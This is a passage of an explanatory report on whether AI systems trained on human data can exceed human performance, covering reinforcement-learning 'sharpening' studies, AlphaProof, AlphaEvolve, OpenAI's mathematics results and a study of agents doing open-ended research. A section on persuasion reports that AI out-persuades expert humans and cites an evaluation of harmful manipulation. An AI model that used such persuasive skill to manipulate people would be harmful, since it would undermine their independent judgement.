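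The size of the adjustment depends on how the other attempts went. In the method used by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, each attempt gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 fail, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

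Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers usually have a model imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they believed that imitating human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding better, non-human ways to reason. Their verifier checked the final answer and the format, so the model could reach the answer in any way.

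Guo and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the rate to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average contestant's, though the researchers did not compare the model with the best contestants. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, which nobody had shown it how to do at this stage.

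DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run involved about 5.3 million attempts at problems, close to the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. But AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model that had trained on 14.8 trillion words and word pieces from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues write that this text contained a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, which let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. People also supplied many of the practice problems and their correct answers, including 26,000 problems from mathematics exams and contests. The researchers left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

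DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore combined human data with trial and error, and its success is consistent with Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation alone is not enough. It is less clear that human examples would have limited its performance. The company's next model, DeepSeek-R1, began by imitating a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, which people and another model had rewritten in a more human style. An early version scored 59.0% on the AIME, but after further training the final model scored 79.8%, slightly more than R1-Zero. On a Chinese mathematics contest, the final model scored 78.8%, while R1-Zero scored 88.1%.

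### Counting what a model can solve

A model's average score can rise because it solves new problems or because it solves familiar ones more often. To tell these apart, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and its score on a test is the average over all the problems.

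Suppose a test has two problems. The model before reinforcement learning, called the *base model*, solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 45% |
| 8 | 21% | 50% |
| 32 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

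With one attempt, the trained model is 15 times as likely to succeed as the base model. From 28 attempts onwards, the base model is more likely to succeed. After 28 attempts, it has a 76% chance of having solved A and a 25% chance of having solved B, an average of just over 50%, and both chances keep rising with more attempts. The trained model stays at 50% because it never solves B.

In practice, researchers don't know p. They run n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

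pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would all be wrong. If 3 of 256 attempts were right, for example, the estimate for pass@64 is 58%.

### Evidence that training only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in real models. They compared models before and after training with a verifier on problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

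In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
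| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with little drop in pass@256. The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 percentage points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. The drop in pass@256 also depends on the training method. Of six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three kept pass@256 on the new problems slightly above the base model's.

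The researchers also checked which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After training, it solved 19, all among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, although two problems are a small sample.

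Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes models more likely to use the ways of reasoning they already have, rather than teaching them fundamentally new ones. Other researchers call this effect *sharpening*.

On this measure, a model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, copying a stronger system extended what a model could solve, while trial and error did not. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned by trial and error, so its solutions were not human demonstrations.

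Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions. A language model can write vastly more texts than a Go player has moves to choose from, so it needs pre-training on human text as a starting point. But pre-training also makes the model unlikely to try unfamiliar approaches, and most departures from what it has learned produce nonsense, which reinforcement learning then discourages.

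Even if this is right, a model could still exceed human performance, because its limit is what the base model can produce in a few hundred attempts, and people may not be able to do the same. The trained model in the experiment above was also far from that limit. Its pass@1 on new problems never exceeded 29%, while the base model's pass@256 was 69%, so sharpening alone could still more than double its score.

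Sharpening with a verifier can also correct mistakes that low-temperature sampling would repeat. An imitator that always gives its most likely answer repeats any mistake that most of its demonstrators make. A verifier can identify a correct answer that the model gives only once in 100 attempts, and training can then make it the model's most likely answer.

### How training makes a model lose solutions

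In the two-problem example, training on problem A somehow made problem B unsolvable. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, explain how this can happen. One network with one set of weights has to solve every problem, so an adjustment for one problem also affects the others. For a small adjustment, they show that

change in log-probability of a solution to another problem ≈ η × K × A.

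Here η is the size of the training step, A is the advantage of the attempt the model just learned from, and K measures how much adjusting the weights for one solution also affects the other. Suppose the model tries to solve a problem by drawing a diagram and gets it wrong, so A is negative. If K is positive between that attempt and the correct solution to another problem, which also uses a diagram, the correct solution becomes less likely. Nguyen and colleagues call this *negative interference*.

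The model can't easily repair the damage, because it learns only from its own attempts. With 16 attempts at each problem, it has a 56% chance of solving A at least once but only a 15% chance of solving B, so most of the time it learns nothing about how to solve B. If interference from A lowers B's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of seeing a right answer to B falls below 2%. Training comes to be dominated by the problems that the model could already solve, which the researchers call a *winner-take-all* effect.

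In models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, pass@1 rose steadily, but after about 300 training steps pass@256 fell below the base model's level and kept falling. Across pairs of saved versions of a model, more interference correlated with a larger drop in pass@k.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model rarely solved and discouraged it from losing its earlier solutions. Pass@k then improved throughout training. So the loss that Yue and colleagues observed comes at least partly from the training procedure, which developers can correct.

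### Evidence that training can go further

Researchers can't easily tell whether a commercial model has learned something new, because nobody knows everything in its pre-training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the study that found the crossing) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by creating all the data themselves. They generated arithmetic word problems that needed a set number of operations, and pre-trained models with 100 million weights on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

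On problems with up to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches the sharpening view. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly ever solve. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too easy or much too hard.

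Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds real capability only when pre-training has not covered the task heavily and the practice problems lie at the model's edge of competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They think this reconciles the earlier findings, because mathematics and programming problems like those in Yue and colleagues' tests are already common in pre-training data.

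The models still needed to have seen the basics in pre-training. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often pre-training included word problems with one kind of setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to solve them. When they made up 1%, the model learned to solve versions with up to 20 operations, even if those in pre-training had only two.

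This is a small but clear case of a system surpassing its demonstrations. No pre-training example had more than 10 operations, yet the model learned to solve problems with twice as many. However, the model was already familiar with all the operations, and the researchers' software supplied the right answers.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can search for information. A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of this film?" takes two searches, because the second needs the name found by the first. A model that can search only once per attempt can't look up both facts, however many times it tries. The researchers therefore measured pass@(k, T), the probability of at least one success in k attempts, each with up to T rounds of searching.

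The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight model on the same 200 questions. One learned by trial and error, and the other imitated expert solutions that they built from the facts marked as relevant in the dataset. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to 5 searches per attempt.

| Kind of problem | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
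|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, with the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarges what a model can do when it has to gather information in sequence, but the evidence for this is weak. In the last row, the trained model solved five problems that the base model never solved, and failed on one that the base model could solve. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five. On the mathematics problems, both models solved the same number in total, and each solved three that the other missed.

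The comparison with imitation is stronger. On the questions with dependent searches, reinforcement learning solved nine that imitation didn't, while the reverse happened only once. By the same calculation, chance would produce such a split only about one time in 50. Even so, Zhai and colleagues found that the model trained by reinforcement learning used the base model's search strategies in different proportions rather than inventing new ones, and got better mainly at reasoning from what it found.

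Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by giving the model a little help from a teacher. They first had the model attempt each problem 256 times to measure how hard it was. Then they chose 10 problems the model could only just solve and 10 just out of reach, and trained it to imitate the teacher's solutions to them. Finally, they applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a larger set of suitable problems. They did all this three times, measuring the difficulty again each time.

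Combining demonstrations with trial and error raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, across five models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the models had demonstrations, the gain doesn't show that they could have found the missing ideas alone. But it suggests that a few demonstrations may be enough to get trial and error started on a problem where it would otherwise fail.

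Training for longer may also help. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a model with 1.5 billion weights in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. However, its mathematics and programming scores are pass@1, so the gains could reflect sharpening. Some of the improvement on easy puzzles probably came from learning the required answer format.

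The base models in these studies had between 100 million and 32 billion weights, and the clearest gains came from the smallest models and artificial problems. The studies are therefore weak evidence of what training on a much larger scale can do.

### Ability or luck

The sharpening view relies on pass@k with a large k, but a model can get a high score on that measure by guessing. If a test has only 30 possible answers and a model picks one at random, its pass@1 is about 3%, but its pass@256 is over 99.9%. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show this in *Beyond Pass@k* with a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. Given 8,192 attempts at each problem, the base model answered every one correctly at least once. More generally, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any problem that a model has some chance of solving.

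Dragoi and colleagues propose instead to measure the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts, which they call *Cover@τ*. In the two-problem example, neither problem meets a threshold of 20% before training, and one does afterwards. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with more weight on low thresholds as k grows. At k = 256, over 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 2%.

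The table gives their results for five kinds of mathematics problem, averaged over test problems that differed from the training problems.

| Model | Pass@1 | Problems solved on at least 20% of attempts | Problems solved on at least 80% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 15% | 1% |
| After DeepSeek's method of reinforcement learning | 18% | 23% | 12% |
| After a version that encourages exploration | 28% | 34% | 23% |

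By this measure, training greatly increased the number of problems that the model could be relied on to solve.

Guessing does not explain away the crossing, though. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The base models really could solve these problems, but very unreliably.

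Whether that counts as an ability depends on how many attempts someone can afford and whether they can recognise a success. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and each attempt costs one cent. A correct solution then costs $10,000 on average. This could be a good price for a proof that mathematicians have wanted for years, if a proof checker can identify it. Without some way to identify it, the correct solution is lost among hundreds of thousands of wrong ones. Someone who asks the model once will almost certainly get a wrong answer, so in practice the model can't solve the problem.

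The claim that training adds nothing new is trivial if the model gets unlimited attempts. A program that typed words at random would eventually write every proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network likewise gave every legal move some probability, so enough random games would include all the moves it later played. By that standard, self-play taught it nothing, so the sharpening claim has to be made for a specific number of attempts. Yue and colleagues used between 128 and 1,024, which is practical if a verifier can check the answers.

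Sharpening can also produce new ability on longer problems. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 20-step problem only about once in a million attempts, but it will solve a 3-step problem one time in eight and can practise on those. If practice raises its success rate at each step to 90%, it will solve the 20-step problem about one time in eight. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. This may be how Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models learned to solve problems with 15 to 20 operations by practising on shorter ones.

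### Systems that write their own problems

A model that improves will need new problems at its edge of competence, and people may not write them fast enough. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that writes its own. It uses short computer programs, and each task is based on a program, an input and the resulting output. The model sees part of this information and has to work out the rest:

- In *deduction*, it gets the program and the input and has to predict the output.
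- In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it.
- In *induction*, it gets a description with some inputs and outputs, and has to write the program.

To create a deduction or abduction task, the model looks at a few earlier tasks and proposes a new program and input. The system then runs the program to get the true output. It rejects the task if the program is not valid code, does something unsafe or gives different outputs for the same input. For an induction task, the model takes an existing program and writes a description and several new inputs for it, and the system runs the program to get the outputs.

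The "zero" in the name refers only to the data for reinforcement learning. The table shows what people still supply.

| What the system needs | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Web pages and e-books, mostly by people | The text its starting model learned from |
| Worked solutions after pre-training | None | None |
| Practice problems | Mostly from people, including exams and contests | The model writes them |
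| Right answers | Reference answers and test suites | The results of running programs |
| Form of the tasks | Chosen by the researchers | The programming language, three kinds of task and the safety checks, all chosen by the researchers |

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Absolute Zero starts with a pre-trained model that has learned from people how to write programs. A model that had never been trained on programs would produce almost nothing that runs, so it would have no tasks to practise on.

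Running a program shows what it does, but the system could generate correct puzzles endlessly without learning anything useful from them. It could also keep producing one familiar kind of puzzle, much as KataGo's self-play rarely produced the large rings of stones that it misjudged. People therefore still have to choose the kinds of tasks that lead to skills they care about.

Outside programming, a system that writes its own questions also needs another source of correct answers. It could treat its most common answer as correct, but training would then reinforce any mistake it usually makes, as with a vote among demonstrators. Training on more such questions would only strengthen the mistake.

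A model could also learn partly from people and partly from itself by practicing on real software. One copy of the model could insert a bug into a working program, another could try to fix it, and the program's tests would show whether the repair worked. The two copies could produce any number of new exercises, and harder ones as they improved. But people would have written the original program and decided what it should do, and the tests would catch only the mistakes their authors had thought to check for.

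## Above-human results from systems that combine human data with trial and error

Most of the strongest AI systems learn first from human text and then by trial and error, and some now outperform the best people at particular tasks. These results are evidence about whether human performance is a ceiling for AI, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the system learned from people, what it learned by trial and error, which people it beat and who checked the result.

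### From human proofs to an Olympiad medal

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. It didn't beat the best people, but its developers published an unusually full account of how it learned. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training.

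The first two relied on people. A network with 3 billion weights practised predicting the next word on about 300 billion words and word pieces of code and mathematics. It then imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library.

In the third stage, AlphaProof learned from its own attempts at problems people had written. A language model translated about a million of these problems into Lean many times each, producing about 80 million statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. For each statement, AlphaProof ran a search like AlphaZero's, in which the network suggested steps and estimated how many remained. Each step subtracted one point from the score, so shorter proofs scored better. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the successful proofs and disproofs. A tenth of its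 training examples in this stage still came from Mathlib.

Hubert and colleagues tracked the network from the end of the imitation stage and found that its success on unseen problems rose throughout the third stage. By the end, it solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. This is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, at least for the amounts of search they tried.

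At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs by the official rules and gave all four full marks. The combined score of 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. The problems AlphaProof solved included the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved.

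AlphaProof had help that the contestants didn't. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones before looking for a full proof. Each proof also took two to three days.

AlphaProof was still learning during those days. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem, such as simpler cases, and AlphaProof practised on them. The table shows how search and this extra practice affected its results on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems.

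| Average computation per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Search for 2 minutes on one AI chip | 33.2% |
| Search for 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% |
| Practice on variations, 50 chip-days | 53.9% |
| Practice on variations, 500 chip-days | 58.3% |

AlphaProof did better than most of the world's strongest school mathematicians but worse than the best, and it had much more time than they did. A year later, an OpenAI language model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems, enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, in the same two sessions of four and a half hours that contestants get. Three former IMO winners graded the proofs, but OpenAI ran the test itself and disclosed little about how it had trained the model.

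### A shorter way to multiply matrices

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model that learned programming from human code proposes changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. The language model's weights stay the same, so the trial and error takes place entirely in the search for better programs.

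One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers, or matrices, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 matrix of smaller blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

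Anyone can check the method by multiplying out its formulas. A method from 1968 complicates the comparison with people, because it also takes 48 multiplications for ordinary numbers. But the older method relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is not true of blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's both work on blocks, so they can be applied repeatedly to speed up larger calculations. When applied four times over to 256 by 256 matrices, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 8% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

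AlphaEvolve beat the best method of its kind that people had published in more than 50 years. Within weeks, other researchers improved on the result by finding a 48-multiplication method that doesn't require complex numbers.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Problems with known answers are becoming less useful for comparing the strongest systems with people. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems. A second run also solved 6, bringing the total to 8 different problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions. It has since said that its models' performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks has saturated, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated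 Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Solving an open problem is a higher standard, because no person is known to have done it. The harder people had tried to solve the problem, the higher the standard.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a large number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An unreleased general-purpose model produced the disproof. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematics professor, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture.

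The proof was only 18 pages long, partly because it relied on a deep theorem that people had already proved. When others translated the proof into Lean, they had to derive that theorem from first principles, and the translation came to 1.2 million lines of code.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results from an early version of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated its arguments into Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that Lean can confirm a proof, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. At that point, none of the ten had gone through peer review.

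Lean also doesn't check where an idea came from. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The model may still have done something new with those ideas, but its proofs were closer to existing human work than they first appeared.

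OpenAI also didn't reveal how many problems it had spent money on without reaching a solution, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation. Willison misread that figure as the cost of each solution, but his objection stands either way.

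### A test that counts the failures

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. He picked those he considered important and difficult, because many other Erdős problems had attracted little attention and turned out to be easy. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of mathematics papers.

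GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

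Astra solved two of the problems every time, so luck can't explain those results. On the last two, a single attempt could easily have missed the solution. Astra tried most of the remaining problems two to five times each and failed every time. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

Failing at the other 63 doesn't put Astra below human level, since no person had solved them either. The test may also understate what Astra can do, because it had to both find each proof and translate it into Lean within the same budget. Translation can be a large job, as it was for the May disproof.

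On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, so this time the number of attempts is roughly known. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

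The release included major claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the results but didn't endorse them. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

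Some of these manuscripts addressed problems on Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 of 68 by 29 October, and that OpenAI's release accounted for many of them. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

Even where a proof is right, outsiders can't check how the model found it. OpenAI said nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it didn't release the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Some results were acknowledged exceptions to this procedure, including one on the Riemann zeta function, which is central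 to the study of prime numbers.

### Persuading people

No program can check persuasion the way Lean checks a proof, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

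The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers, debaters from the world championships, and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament organised by the researchers. AI was reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, had hours of live practice, and could win bonuses of £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers made it reply at human speed, with messages of human length, coached experts could match it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments consistent with this, in which how much factual information a model's replies contained mattered more than the model's size or how far it tailored its message to the individual.

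This counts against the idea that a system built on human text can't beat the best people, because a canvasser has to hold the conversation at human speed. But the system need not have discovered a new way to persuade. A model that had only imitated human writing would have been trained on text about far more subjects than any debater has read about, and it would type faster. It would then be beating individuals with what people know collectively, which the ceiling argument allows if the limit is all human knowledge rather than the best person's ability.

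The result also does not show what imitation can do alone, because chatbots usually learn from human ratings too, and raters may have rewarded detailed, well-informed answers. To find out whether that mattered, researchers would have to repeat the experiments with the same model before and after this training. The experiments measured how much the AI swayed people, not whether its arguments were true.

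### Where people still do better

AlphaProof's skill varied by subject within Olympiad mathematics. With the most practice, it solved 75.7% of past problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements. Both problems it failed to solve at the 2024 IMO were in combinatorics. The system that translated its practice problems into Lean was also weakest in this subject, so AlphaProof may have had less suitable material to practise on.

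Hubert and colleagues also point to a larger gap. Competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians invent new ones and decide which questions are interesting.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of judgement in their own field. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data a model receives has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

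They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, except that the researchers fixed one software bug. They had surveyed the literature well, run hundreds of experiments, and started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

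Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later named. The agents needed to change the research, but they mostly added caveats to their conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a reward for reinforcement learning. However, both papers were poor, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

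Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading AI-written work and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The researchers saw similar failures when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

Agents have done much better at AI research when a program could score every attempt. The Claude agents that beat two human researchers at weak-to-strong training had such a score, and Kirgis and colleagues put AlphaEvolve in the same category. The agents that wrote the rejected papers had no score, so they had to judge for themselves whether an idea deserved more work.

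### How much each ingredient contributed

Mathematics now has several sound counterexamples to the claim that systems built on human data must stay below the best people at every task. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research.

These results don't contradict Silver and Sutton's claim, which is about imitation alone. AlphaProof learned by trial and error, AlphaEvolve used it to search, and OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Silver co-wrote the AlphaProof paper, which presents the system as a success for learning from grounded experience. Someone who thinks human data is the essential ingredient can point to the 300 billion words of text that AlphaProof was trained on, and the Olympiad result can't settle which view is right.

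AlphaProof's developers measured the same network before and after reinforcement learning, and with different amounts of search and extra practice. All three improved its performance. But every version began with human text and human proofs, so these comparisons don't measure how well the system would have done without them.

OpenAI's results are harder to interpret because the company hasn't published comparable tests. A proof might come from an idea in a recent human paper, from skills the model acquired in reinforcement learning, or from a long search. The model might also find a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature.

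The number of attempts matters as well. If a system has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem and its developer gives it 4,000 problems, it will solve about 40. Someone who sees only those 40 proofs can't tell that it failed 99% of the time. A mathematician who spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems would need about six years of full-time work. A system could therefore solve more open problems than any living person while being worse than many specialists at a problem chosen at random from their field.

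This doesn't make a correct proof less valuable, but it does affect what we can infer from the proof about the system's ability. Epoch's fixed budget controls for the number of attempts, but it can't show how much of Astra's ability comes from human data, because all five models had learned from human text.

As more mathematicians use AI in their research, it will become harder to find out what the best of them can do without it. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

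To measure what human data contributes, researchers would have to train two systems with the same network, practice problems, search and number of attempts, and give only one of them human text and proofs. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master came fairly close to this comparison in Go, although they also differed in other ways. In mathematics, the system without human data could receive its problems in Lean, so it wouldn't have to understand English. But a network with random weights would hardly ever write a valid step in Lean, so it might never receive a reward.

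## Whether human data should be left out altogether, and what each view predicts

Two new companies are trying to build AI that relies less on human data. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence plans a learner that starts without human data in any field. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed's Oak Lab wants to build one that never stops learning, and its founders are less strict about what it starts with.

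### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver told WIRED that human data is a "fossil fuel". The data is useful but its supply is finite, whereas a system that learns from its own actions can always produce more experience. Sequoia Capital describes his planned system as a "superlearner" that would learn everything this way, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs. It would have to rediscover language, science and mathematics before it could go beyond them.

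Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). Sovereign AI, a British government fund, also invested, and it offers the companies it backs time on the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). Google Cloud is supplying Ineffable with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

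Ineffable does not appear to have published any results yet. Three of the six senior researchers and managers who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, their best-known joint success. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, began by imitating human games, the kind of data that Ineffable plans to do without.

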